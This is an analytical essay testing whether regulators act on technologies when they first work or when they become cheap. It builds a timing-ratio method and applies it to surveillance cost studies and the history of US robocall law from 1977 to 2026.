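# Do Regulators Act on Technologies When They Become Cheap or When They First Work?

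## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

New technologies usually reach the public before any law that deals with them by name. A laboratory or company shows that something can be done, other firms copy and improve it, the price falls, and many people take it up. At some point in this process, legislators, agencies, courts and police begin to act. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a paper on how governments handle new risks, gives the usual account that technologies emerge and then laws respond. But "emerge" can mean the first working prototype or the hundred-dollar version in a shop, which can be decades apart. The legal scholar Chesterman (2023) argued that the real question with emerging technologies is when to regulate, and nobody can answer that without a clearer starting point.

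The length of a regulatory lag depends heavily on the starting point. Readers debated where to start under *Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*, a post on the forum LessWrong that tried to estimate how long governments take to react. One reader counted from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 and got 23 years to the first US federal aviation statute, in 1926, but only 17 to Britain's first rules. For drones, a commenter suggested two quite different starting points: the first major military use, or the year when a civilian could buy a satellite-guided drone able to carry a small bomb for under $3,000.

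The claim is that governments act on a technology when it becomes cheap and widely usable, rather than when someone first shows that it works. We can test it against the histories of robocalls, file sharing, drones, encryption and synthetic media (computer-made images, audio and video that pass for real).

### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that regulators act because a technology has become cheap. This implies that if the price had stayed high and everything else had gone the same way, the law would have come much later or never. The weak form is only that most action comes after the technology has become cheap, whatever triggers it.

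High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, shows why late action by a regulator is weak evidence that price was the cause. According to the LessWrong notes, this kind of trading became possible in 1998 and stayed marginal until 2005. In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, published rules that paused trading in a share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. That timing is consistent with a reaction to spreading use, but the rules also came about a month after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which the Dow Jones index fell more than 9% at its worst point. The crash was a focusing event, a sudden and widely reported incident that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. High-speed trading had also never become cheap. A few hundred firms did it, and some paid $2,000 a month for six square feet of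 floor beside an exchange's computers.

If the strong form of the claim is true, price trends can be used to forecast regulation, and a dangerous technology that stays expensive will go unregulated however well people understand the danger. If only the weak form is true, price may play no causal role, and a scandal could bring a law at any price. Nobody has settled the question for AI. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* reports a surge in AI laws whose cause is unknown, and speculates that it is some mix of striking breakthroughs, public attention and reactions to crises. Laws prompted by breakthroughs would count against the claim, because a breakthrough is a first demonstration.

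The closest thing to an earlier test is Kołacz and Quintavalla's *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation* (2018), which traces the rules on money, windmills and data storage over several centuries. Its best case is Dutch windmills. From the fifteenth century, they pumped water off low farmland into a holding basin, and eventually there were so many that the basin threatened to flood the fields around it. The regional water authorities then began to issue windmill permits, and in 1562 the authority in Delfland fixed the water level. The rules were therefore a response to the number of mills rather than to their invention. But Kołacz and Quintavalla chose to leave out "fear-driven" legislation, which is passed before a technology spreads and would count against the pattern. Wide use also doesn't imply cheapness, since drainage mills spread even though they were expensive for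 an ordinary farmer.

### Four terms

*Capability emergence* is the first public demonstration that a technology can do the thing later regulated, however expensive the demonstration is, even if it takes a million dollars and a team of engineers.

*Cost collapse* is a fall of at least tenfold, within a few years, in the money, time and skill an ordinary user needs to get a usable result.

*Mass access* is the stage at which large numbers of people without special skill or funds use the technology, with about a million users as the working threshold. It needs its own date because sales can take off well before the price collapses. *Will It Ever Fly?*, a marketing study of new household products, found that sales of 16 products launched after the Second World War took off six years after launch on average, when the price was still 63% of its starting level and market penetration was 1.7%. According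 to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus studied 30 innovations from the past 150 years, from sewing machines to CD players, in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* and found that the arrival of competing firms explained the takeoff better than price did. A law could therefore follow mass access but come before the cost collapse, which would support the claim that regulators act when a technology becomes popular and weaken the claim that they act when it becomes cheap.

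*Regulatory action* is a statute, agency rule, court ruling or enforcement step aimed at the technology or its use. The kind of action always needs to be specified, because a legislature and a police force can act years apart. In the LessWrong notes' example of telephone hacking, hobbyists discovered how to make free calls in the mid-1960s, Congress passed computer-crime statutes in the mid-1980s, and serious enforcement began only around 1990.

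### Why cost includes time and skill

A free technology can still be hard to use. PGP, a program for encrypting email, cost private users little or nothing in the 1990s. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar gave volunteers 90 minutes to sign and encrypt one message with PGP 5.0, and most failed. About fifteen years later, researchers at Brigham Young University repeated the exercise with ten pairs of people using Mailvelope, a newer tool that works inside ordinary webmail. SC Media's *Modern PGP is unusable according to academic study* reports that one pair communicated securely.

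There is a rough way to put money, time and skill on one scale. Add the money price of an attempt to the value of the hours it takes, then divide by the share of attempts that succeed:

**cost of a usable result = (money + hours × hourly wage) ÷ success rate**

Suppose a free program takes an hour and a half to use and works for one person in ten. At a wage of $20 an hour, a usable result costs $30 ÷ 0.1, or $300. If a later free program does the same job in a minute for nearly everyone, the cost falls to about 33 cents, a 900-fold drop with no change in the program's price. The formula probably understates the cost of the difficult program, because it assumes that people who fail can try again with the same odds, and many would fail every time.

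### Old laws that already apply

Existing law may already cover a technology that has no statute of its own. Bennett Moses (2003) notes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. In her view, most inventions require little change in the law. Problems arise when a new kind of conduct fits no existing category. In 1955, for example, an English court had to decide whether accepting a contract by telex was like accepting it by telephone or by post, because different rules governed the two. The court chose the telephone, which made the law on telex clear without any legislation.

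Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, divide legal responses into extending existing law by analogy, making new law, and rethinking a whole legal regime. A count of new statutes misses the extensions, so it can leave out much of the regulation of a technology such as gene therapy. According to *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has had the power since 1962 to approve drugs before anyone sells them, and gene therapies fitted readily into its existing procedure for experimental treatments. Self-driving cars fitted existing rules less well because these treat drivers and vehicles separately and assign them to different authorities.

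In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the general law of injury, contract and crime can nearly always cope with new technologies, while technology-specific statutes tend to result from panic. If he is right, the date of the first new statute reflects alarm as much as control. He may be too confident, since a review described in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?* counted fifty present or future gaps that AI opens in US law. Still, plaintiffs do turn to general law first. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Platkin LLP asks a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under a California statute that covers all kinds of unfair business practices.

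The regulation of calls that use AI-cloned voices could defensibly be dated to either 1991 or 2024. In 1991 Congress restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces that statute, opened an inquiry into AI calls in November 2023 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation*, 2024). In February 2024 it issued a declaratory ruling that "confirms" that the 1991 wording includes voice cloning (Gomez, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2024). Cooley's *FCC* (2024), a law firm's briefing, notes that such a ruling can only clarify existing rules. New rules need a public proposal and a round of comments, and the FCC began that process in August 2024 with *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From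 Unwanted Robocalls* (2024).

When a regulator extends an old statute to a new technology, the test should therefore use the date of the extension, not the date of the statute. The February 2024 ruling counts as legal action on voice cloning, and the 1991 Act is recorded separately as existing law. Otherwise, a law could appear to predate the technology it governs by thirty years.

### Seven dates

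Each history needs the same dates, as far as the record allows.

| Date | How to fix it |
|---|---|
| First demonstration | The year someone first shows in public that the technology can do the thing later regulated |
| Cost collapse | The year in which the fall in an ordinary user's total cost reaches tenfold |
| Mass access | The year in which ordinary users number about a million |
| First law | The earliest statute, agency rule or court ruling aimed at the technology |
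| Main law | The statute, rule or ruling that sets most of the limits on its use |
| First enforcement against suppliers | The first fine, lawsuit or prosecution against a maker or distributor |
| First enforcement against ordinary users | The first such step against people who merely use it |

Careful people could disagree about which law is the main one. The date of the cost collapse is even harder to determine, because price records are patchy and a tenfold fall takes several years.

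### The timing ratio

The timing ratio compares how long the law took with how long the price took, both counted from the first demonstration:

**timing ratio = (year of legal action − year of first demonstration) ÷ (year of cost collapse − year of first demonstration)**

A value above 1 means the law came after the collapse, and a value below 1 means it came before, while the technology was still expensive. An *anticipatory law* is one passed before the technology is in wide use. Nevada's 2011 statute on self-driving cars is an example, since nobody could buy such a car yet.

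Take an invented device, a handheld scanner that shows people moving on the far side of a wall. An engineer demonstrates it in 2000. Its purchase price then goes like this:

| Year | 2000 | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $50,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |

The scanner's price falls tenfold between 2006 and 2010, so the cost collapse dates to 2010. Suppose a legislature passes a narrow first law in 2011 and the main law in 2016. The ratio is 11 ÷ 10, or 1.1, for the first law and 16 ÷ 10, or 1.6, for the main one. Both ratios are above 1 because both laws come after the cost collapse.

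Suppose also that, until the 2012 model, nobody could read the screen without an 80-hour course, which at $25 an hour adds $2,000 to each buyer's cost. The total cost is then $32,000 in 2006 and $5,000 in 2010, only about a sixfold fall, and the fall doesn't pass tenfold until 2012. The first law's ratio becomes 11 ÷ 12, or 0.92, so a law that seemed to follow the collapse now precedes it. The main law's ratio drops to 16 ÷ 12, or 1.33, so that law still follows the collapse.

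A two-year error can therefore reverse the verdict only for a law that falls within about two years of the collapse. The size of the ratio is less reliable than whether it is above or below 1. If a historian finds a working scanner from 1990, the numerator and denominator each grow by ten years and the main law's ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.3, although the law still came six years after the collapse. For that reason, the gap in years belongs next to the ratio.

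The method is least reliable for fast-moving technologies. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of using AI models to solve a set of mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. At those rates, a tenfold fall takes about nine months or about two years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a home graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. When the first demonstration and the price collapse are that close together, a one-year error can double or halve the ratio.

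We can't calculate the ratio for a technology that has not become cheap, but we can set an upper limit on it. If a law came 6 years after the demonstration and the price is still high after 20 years, the ratio must be below 6/20, or 0.3.

### What would settle it

The weak form gains support if the main law's ratio is above 1 in most of the histories and stays above 1 when the collapse date is moved two years either way. Ratios mostly below 1 would refute it. Five cases can provide only limited evidence, because if each law were equally likely to come before or after the collapse, at least four of the five would come after it about 19% of the time.

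Laws that came earlier where prices fell earlier would be better evidence for the strong form than late laws alone, especially alongside expensive technologies that people feared but governments left unregulated. Late laws are not enough because legislatures are slow. If they take ten years to do anything and prices collapse in five, every ratio will be near 2 even if falling prices don't cause regulation. A technology that governments controlled while it was rare and costly would count against the strong form, as would one that stayed cheap and unregulated for years until a scandal.

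Some results would not settle the question. If the price collapse, mass access and a scandal all fall within the same two years, the dates cannot show which one prompted regulators to act. A first law may also precede the collapse while the main law and all the enforcement follow it. The choice of cases can bias the result too. Bennett Moses (2007) observes in *Recurring Dilemmas* that not every technology generates litigation and legal scholarship. Those that never did are easy to leave out of a list of famous regulatory fights.

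## Why would a falling price move regulators more than a first demonstration?

The best-known explanation of late regulation comes from the British historian of science David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, a government could easily change its course but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies and customers have built their plans around the technology and resist limits on it. Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car.

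The "pacing problem" is the related idea that technology changes faster than law can follow. Kaal, in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law’s Diminishing Capacity*, adds that agencies have also slowed down. They now face heavier legal and evidentiary burdens, gridlock blocks new statutes, and legislators often need a crisis before they act.

Neither Collingridge's dilemma nor the pacing problem explains what prompts regulators to act. In Collingridge's dilemma, regulators eventually learn about a technology's effects, but they could learn from a price collapse, a scandal or a slow build-up of injuries. The pacing problem concerns only how long governments take. Kaal does mention crises, but a crisis can happen whatever the technology's price.

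*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, comes closer to identifying a trigger. Control usually lagged behind innovation and then caught up. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers clean them up, even though people understood how exhaust fumes caused damage. As the number of cars or factories grew, campaigners found it easier to convince people that the harm justified limits. The trigger was scale, as it was with the Dutch windmills. Scale often increases after a fall in price, but a government that reacts to scale may never consider the price.

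### Cost as a substitute for law

*Structural Rights in Privacy*, by the legal scholar Surden (2007), links price and law more directly. It treats law as one of several things that make conduct difficult or expensive. Another is a *structural constraint*, a practical cost or difficulty that prevents conduct without any law forbidding it. Some structural constraints are deliberate, such as a fence, while others are unplanned by-products of the state of technology.

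One of Surden's examples is court records, which often contain social security numbers and financial details. The public in the United States could always read them, but people had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and look through thousands of pages, so hardly anyone did it on a large scale. That protection disappeared once courts put searchable files online. Surden calls this a "rights-shift" and compares it to the repeal of a privacy law, though no legislature voted for the change.

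He borrows from economists the idea that a law deters people by the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty. Adding the practical cost gives a simple condition for when someone will hold back:

**practical cost + (chance of punishment × penalty) > gain from the conduct**

Suppose a stranger's financial details are worth $200 to a snoop. If finding them on paper takes 20 hours at $25 an hour, the search costs $500 and no law is needed to deter it. If an online search costs $1, the snoop gains $199, so the expected penalty has to be at least $199 to deter the search. With a 1% chance of punishment, that takes a penalty of about $20,000.

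A first demonstration leaves the practical cost high, so it creates little need for a law. A falling price creates that need only if the cost drops below what someone would gain from the conduct. If the cost fell tenfold, from $500,000 to $50,000, it would still deter a snoop who stood to gain $200. The tenfold definition of a cost collapse is therefore only a rough guide to when a law becomes necessary.

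Surden also gives a reason to expect the law to be late. A practical barrier tends to stop conduct almost completely and then fail suddenly. While it works, policymakers have no reason to notice that they depend on it, and by the time a public debate starts, the protection is often gone. He wants policymakers to identify early which costs a new technology will lower, and to act before it spreads. His examples show how a need for law can arise, but he doesn't measure how often legislatures meet that need.

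### Courts that restore a balance

Judges may respond to this kind of change more regularly than legislatures do. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2011) argues that the US Supreme Court tightens constitutional limits on government searches and seizures when a new tool makes evidence much easier for the police to get, and loosens them when a tool helps criminals. For example, cars made it easier to commit crimes and get away, and the police can search a car without the warrant they would need for a house.

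In this theory, the trigger is a shift in power between police and suspects. A falling price can cause such a shift, but so can a new capability that is still rare. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court required police to get a warrant before pointing a thermal imaging device at a home, at least while the technology was "not in general public use". Such devices were still uncommon then. Heat-sensing thermometers have since gone on sale for about $50, and Kerr thinks it is no longer clear whether police need a warrant. The legal limit came before the price fell, and the cheaper devices may have weakened it.

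Kerr also argues that judges should hold back until a technology and its uses have settled, partly because waiting leaves room for Congress to act. He points to wiretapping, which the Supreme Court allowed without a warrant in *Olmstead* (1928), when telephones were relatively new. The Court did not reverse itself until *Katz* (1967), by which time the telephone had become central to private life. The Court similarly held back in 2010, when it avoided a general ruling on the privacy of pager messages. Justice Scalia objected that a court has a duty to decide the cases before it. If judges follow Kerr's advice, their rulings will tend to come after a price fall even if price plays no part in their reasoning.

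Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, replied that most of Kerr's examples don't make a strong case for his theory. Kerr has kept to his view. In his later book, described in Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, he traces the Court's approach back to the late nineteenth century.

### What it costs to follow a suspect

Kerr's theory doesn't include a way to measure how far the balance has shifted. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) proposed using the hourly cost of following someone.

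Bankston and Soltani began with *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. All nine Justices called this a search, but for different reasons. The majority opinion relied on the physical act of attaching the device. Justice Alito, writing for four Justices, relied on the length of the monitoring. He observed that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical, because a four-week tail would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft. Justice Sotomayor joined the majority but agreed with him about long-term tracking, so five Justices held that view. Alito gave no cost figures, so Bankston and Soltani estimated them.

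| Method | Per hour, over 1 day | Per hour, over 1 week | Per hour, over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| One car, two agents | $105 | $105 | $105 |
| Five cars, one agent each | $275 | $275 | $275 |
| Radio beeper, followed by one car | $113 | $106 | $105 |
| Stingray (a fake phone mast in a car) | $105 | $105 | $105 |
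| GPS tracker | $10 | $1.43 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.64 | $1.19 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $4.17 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.18 | $0.04 |

The figures are for federal agents following a vehicle continuously and secretly through a city and its suburbs. An agent costs about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits, or $50 an hour over 2,600 working hours. A car adds about $5 an hour. A lone pursuer soon loses the suspect or gives himself away, but five agents or cars can surround a target so that one always has a clear path to follow. The estimates exclude the purchase price of equipment and the cost of analysing what the agents learn. The phone prices are the fees carriers charged police in 2009.

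Labour explains nearly all the differences in cost. A beeper is a small radio transmitter that agents hide on a car or in its cargo and can follow from two to four miles away. It cuts the team from five people to two, but those two still have to drive behind the suspect. A GPS tracker needs only four hours of labour, because two agents spend an hour fitting it and another hour removing it, with one keeping watch each time. With a $40 monthly service fee, the total is $240 whether the tracker runs for a day or for four weeks.

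Bankston and Soltani then proposed a rule of thumb. If a new technique cuts the cost of the same surveillance by a factor of ten or more, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and is therefore a search under the Fourth Amendment. Following a suspect for 28 days costs $184,800 with a five-car tail, $70,760 with a beeper, and $240 with a GPS tracker. The beeper cuts the cost by a factor of 2.6, and the GPS tracker cuts it by a further factor of 295. The rule matches what the Court did, since in 1983 it let police follow a beeper on public roads without a warrant, and in 2012 five Justices objected to four weeks of GPS tracking.

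Police could already track a car electronically in 1983, but the Supreme Court did not limit this on public roads until tracking had become hundreds of times cheaper. The drop in cost also made a new scale of surveillance possible. After *Jones*, the FBI had to get warrants for about 3,000 GPS trackers or switch them off. Following that many people with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the bureau had.

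But the two cases differed in more than price. The GPS tracker ran unattended for four weeks, and the majority's reason would have applied to an expensive tracker too. Two rulings also can't establish a threshold, since any number from 3 to 290 would separate them as well as 10 does. Bankston and Soltani admit that their choice of 10 is somewhat arbitrary.

The rule is also fragile for short periods of tracking. Over one day, GPS is about 11 times cheaper than a beeper. If fitting or removing either device took ninety minutes instead of an hour, the ratio would drop to about 8 and GPS would no longer trigger the rule. With the original figures, the rule covers even a single day of GPS tracking, which Alito's opinion would probably have allowed, since he accepted relatively short-term monitoring. The essay also compares GPS only with the previous generation of technology, so three successive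 fivefold price falls would make tracking 125 times cheaper without triggering the rule.

The Court has since extended protection to short periods, though on different reasoning. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned phone location records, covering two hours at most, that police obtained from Google after a robbery. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that the Court held, 6–3, that this was a search. According to the ruling's official summary, police could reconstruct people's movements "with no real effort", which fits the cost account. But the Court also rejected the idea that protection begins only once an intrusion "goes too far". That objection concerned the amount of information, not the price, but it could also be raised against a tenfold threshold.

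All of this concerns what surveillance costs the police. Legislatures may react differently when ordinary people get a cheap new capability.

### Rival triggers

Several other things could prompt a government to act, and some tend to appear around the same time as a low price.

One reason is the number of victims, since more victims mean more complaints to legislators and agencies. Another is a focusing event. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a law becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood come together, perhaps only briefly. A crisis can create such an opening. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined how events such as earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents push an issue onto the agenda.

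A third possible trigger is harm to an organised industry. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. James Q. Wilson applied similar reasoning to regulation in 1980, sorting policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The economist George Stigler had gone further in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit (as summarised in Posch 2023, *More than Mere Deadweight*). If these writers are right, a few companies that each lose a lot will get a law sooner than millions of people who each lose a little.

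Governments also want to keep some capabilities for themselves, such as issuing money or intercepting messages. If a technology threatens such a monopoly, they have a reason to control it as soon as anyone shows that it works.

Courts can add to the delay by requiring proof of harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had falsely flagged more than 8,000 people as possible terrorists. The Regulatory Review's *The Doomed Quest for Individual Privacy* (2023) explains that the Supreme Court let people sue only if the company had disclosed their reports to others. Under that approach, people would be unable to sue over a technology that had made harm possible but not yet caused any.

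| Trigger | When action should come | How this differs from the cost account |
|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | Once harm is common | A costly machine that harms millions brings a law, and a cheap one that harms few does not |
| Focusing event | Soon after a scandal or disaster | A cheap technology can go unregulated for years, and a costly one can bring a law quickly |
| Harm to an organised industry | When firms start to lose money | Scattered victims of a cheap technology wait much longer than companies do |
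| Threat to a state monopoly | At or before the first demonstration | Controls come while the technology is still costly |
| Proof of harm in court | After a claimant can show an injury | Private lawsuits fail until then, however cheap the technology is |

A threat to a state monopoly is the easiest trigger to distinguish from a falling price, because it should produce timing ratios below 1. The other triggers will often produce ratios above 1, as a falling price does. A case in which the same cheap technology hurt both a rich industry and a scattered public would help separate the effect of harm to an industry from the effect of price.

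A falling price may also lead to regulation by making scandals more likely. Suppose one use of a technology in 100,000 ends in a scandal. A thousand uses then have about a 1% chance of producing one, while a million uses make it nearly certain. Because people use a technology more when it is cheap, a legislature that reacted only to scandals would still usually act after the price had fallen. This supports a version of the strong form of the claim, since a technology that had stayed expensive would probably have had no scandal. But the date of the law would depend on the scandal, and an unlucky early accident could bring it forward by years.

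### Laws against rare experts

Lawmakers sometimes worry most about people who don't need cheap tools. In *The Myth of the Superuser*, the legal scholar Ohm (2008) uses the title phrase for the exaggerated fear of a highly skilled computer user who can do terrible damage. Ohm argues that Congress typically responds with broad criminal prohibitions because it worries that a narrow law would let such a person go free. The model for this fear is Onel de Guzman, who confessed to writing the ILOVEYOU virus but escaped punishment because Philippine law did not cover what he had done.

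If fear of experts drives legislation, legislators should act while few people have the skill, whereas the cost account implies the opposite. Ohm thinks the fear is misplaced and cites a study by Phil Howard and Kris Erickson of the University of Washington, who found that 60% of reported incidents in which organisations lost personal records involved mismanagement and only 31% involved hackers. That suggests legislators chose the wrong target, though it doesn't show how often they acted early. The virus is also an awkward example of a threat that only experts pose, because writing it took some skill but copying it cost nothing, so one person could harm a great many others. A broad statute may also go largely unused until ordinary people start doing what it forbids, in which case the law would come before the fall in price and most of the enforcement after it.

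Regulators may also be less slow than the pacing problem implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to civil aviation and nuclear power, where a few competent operators and several layers of safety equipment made it possible to control dangers closely even though nobody could fully calculate them. Posch writes that regulators "have invariably adapted to technological change", though never perfectly, and that entrepreneurs who see regulators only as an obstacle miss chances to help write good rules. He supports this with studies of self-driving cars, gene editing and electronic health records in the United States and the European Union.

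"Invariably" is too strong for three cases, especially since he chose them to show different relationships between regulators and innovators. But the cases do include regulators acting early. In his account, they constrained self-driving cars before the technology was finished and genetically modified organisms before they reached the market. They also drove the adoption of electronic health records, so they acted before wide use and helped cause it.

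## Did robocall law follow cheaper dialling?

The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Consumers and Businesses from Fraudulent Robocalls* defines a robocall as a phone call in which an automatic dialler delivers a recorded message. In the United States, these calls became cheap in two stages. In the 1980s, automatic diallers removed most of the labour cost of a sales call. In the 2000s, internet telephony removed most of the extra charge for long-distance calls.

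### State laws before the machines spread

The first diallers were simple. *Automatic telephone caller*, a US patent from about 1976, describes a machine that dials numbers in sequence and plays a recording on each call. In September 1977 the University Daily Kansan (1977), a student newspaper, reported that such a device could place 1,000 calls a day without human help.

Some state legislators acted almost at once. The Nevada Legislature's *Junk Telephone Calls* (1978), a briefing paper for lawmakers, lists five states that restricted recorded sales calls in 1978: Alaska, California, Florida, Maryland and Wisconsin. About 25 states had considered doing so. The sponsor of Maryland's law said it was meant to ban the calling machines before residents invested heavily in them.

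The physicist Walter Baer made the same argument to California's utilities regulator that March. In *Regulating Commercial Telephone Solicitations* (1978), he reported that industry spokesmen objected that hardly anyone was using the machines yet, and he answered that this was "precisely the reason why regulations are needed now". He wanted phone books to print an asterisk beside the name of anyone who refused sales calls. A law student had proposed much the same thing to the regulator in 1965, before the machines arrived, but had lost, partly because few consumers supported him.

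The five states passed their laws in anticipation, which counts against the claim that governments wait for a technology to become cheap. But officials were thinking about prices. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Unsolicited Commercial Telephone Calls* (1978) found that only 5 of the state's 21 independent phone companies had received any complaints in two months. It traced the national concern partly to a possible rise in bulk postage rates, which had not yet happened but could make recorded calls a cheaper way to advertise than mail.

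Bills introduced in Congress in 1977 failed. The FCC opened an inquiry in March 1978, then decided in 1980 and again in 1986 that it didn't need to act.

### The dialler becomes cheap

In 1981, the Christian Science Monitor's *'Will you pay your bills today?' the telephone asks* reported that one service bureau charged $7 for an automated debt-collection call, compared with about $20 for a call by a live collector. By August 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taped Phone Soliciting Hits Static*, a dialling machine cost about $220, roughly what the bureau had charged for 31 calls. One company was making 500,000 calls a day with 1,000 machines.

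Other price reports conflict with that figure. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Telephone Advertising Regulation Act* (1990) called the equipment complex and expensive. The Los Angeles Times' *Not Everyone Hates Those Computerized Phone Calls* reported that one maker's machine cost $1,800 in December 1991, though it dialled up to 1,500 numbers a day and also recorded replies. The buyers were mostly small businesses, including a chimney sweep in Oregon, so an ordinary firm could afford even this model.

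The disagreement matters less for the cost of each call. If a machine lasts one working year of 250 days, the $220 model costs about 0.2 cents a call at 500 calls a day, and the $1,800 model costs about 0.5 cents at 1,500 a day. A live solicitor made about 60 calls a day, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Telephone Advertising Consumer Rights Act* (1991). At an assumed wage of $6 an hour for an eight-hour day, each live call cost 80 cents in wages, at least 160 times the machine's cost per call.

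Callers still had to pay the phone company. A local call could cost almost nothing, but in 1988 a short coast-to-coast call during business hours cost a little under $3 at ordinary rates. The total cost of a long-distance sales call had fallen, but by far less than a factor of ten.

### Congress acts in 1991

State laws multiplied as the machines spread. At least 21 states had restricted automated sales calls by 1988. By October 1991, over 40 had limited the machines or telemarketing in general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Automated Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (1991). But a state could not regulate calls from outside its borders, and enforcement was patchy. The maker of the $1,800 machine still sold a quarter of his output in California thirteen years after the state restricted its use.

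Congress responded in December 1991 with the *Telephone Consumer Protection Act*. It banned using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to call homes unless the recipient had agreed or there was an emergency, and let the FCC make exceptions. Recipients could sue for $500 per call, and a court could triple the award if the caller broke the law knowingly.

Congress found that more than 300,000 solicitors called more than 18 million Americans every day, and attributed the growth to "cost-effective telemarketing techniques". The Senate committee attributed the rise in complaints to more firms selling by phone and to technology that had made automated calls cheaper. Long-distance rates had also fallen by over 40% in a few years. This is unusually direct evidence for the strong form of the claim, since the legislators themselves gave falling cost as a reason for the problem.

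The committee's count of machine calls is less reliable. It reported that 180,000 solicitors used the machines to reach 7 million people a day, which is only 39 people each. At the rate of the company with 1,000 machines, 14,000 machines could have made that many calls, but the manufacturer estimated that more than 70,000 were in use. Either most machines were idle for much of the day or the committee's count was too low.

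Diallers' capabilities had changed little. Congress cited a capacity of 1,000 calls a day, the same figure the student newspaper had printed in 1977. The machines had become cheaper and more common, and annoyance had grown with them, but no single scandal determined when Congress acted. In a 1990 survey of 2,000 adults, 70% found sales calls from a computer very annoying. The committees also heard that recorded calls could tie up a line after the recipient hung up, which could stop someone from calling an ambulance.

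The law also had little organised opposition. The Direct Marketing Association represented large telemarketers that used live callers, so it didn't oppose the Senate bill. The ban mainly hurt small firms, which made it easier to pass regardless of what the machines cost.

### The charge for distance disappears

The 1991 Act did not stop the growth in marketing calls. Kirsch's *Can you hear me now?* reports that they increased by nearly 600% between 1991 and 2002. Some observers blamed new technology and cheaper long-distance rates. In 2002 the FCC reopened its rules, noting that new technology had made telemarketing more cost-effective. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened the national Do Not Call Registry in June 2003. People registered more than 50 million numbers within a few months, and telemarketers had to stop calling them. The registry worked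 best against companies that intended to obey the law.

Internet telephony helped callers that did not obey the law. Software for calling over the internet went on sale in 1995. By about 2010 a bulk caller could reach American phones for roughly a cent a minute or less, so a half-minute message cost about half a cent, even from another continent. The same equipment let callers display any number, a practice called spoofing.

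Three legal changes followed:

- **The FTC's robocall rule (2009)** banned recorded sales calls unless the recipient had agreed in writing.
- **The Truth in Caller ID Act (2010)** made it illegal to spoof a number in order to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.
- **The TRACED Act (2019)** raised penalties, gave the FCC longer to bring cases and required phone companies to authenticate callers' numbers.

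The price of a call matters so much to fraud because the average scam attempt brings in very little. Americans received 29.6 billion scam calls and texts in 2025 and lost $2 billion to them, according to Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*. That is an average loss of about 7 cents per attempt. The average is crude, because it mixes calls with texts and many victims never report a loss. But at that rate, a scammer who pays half a cent per call can make money, while one who paid $3 would lose almost all of that money. In Surden's terms, the high price of calls was a structural constraint on fraud, and cheaper dialling removed it.

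### What the call counts show

The longest-running public estimate of robocalls comes from YouMail, a company that sells a call-blocking app. It counts every automated call, including reminders from pharmacies and schools. The FTC counts complaints about unwanted calls.

| Year | Robocalls (YouMail) | Complaints to the FTC | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | 1.8 million | FTC robocall rule |
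| 2017 | 30.5 billion | 7.1 million | – |
| 2018 | 47.8 billion | – | – |
| 2019 | 58.5 billion | – | TRACED Act |
| 2020 | 45.9 billion | – | – |
| 2021 | 50.5 billion | – | Large phone companies must authenticate numbers |
| 2024 | 52.8 billion | – | FCC ruling on AI voices |
| 2025 | 52.5 billion | Up about 26% on 2024 | – |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 48.7 billion | – | – |

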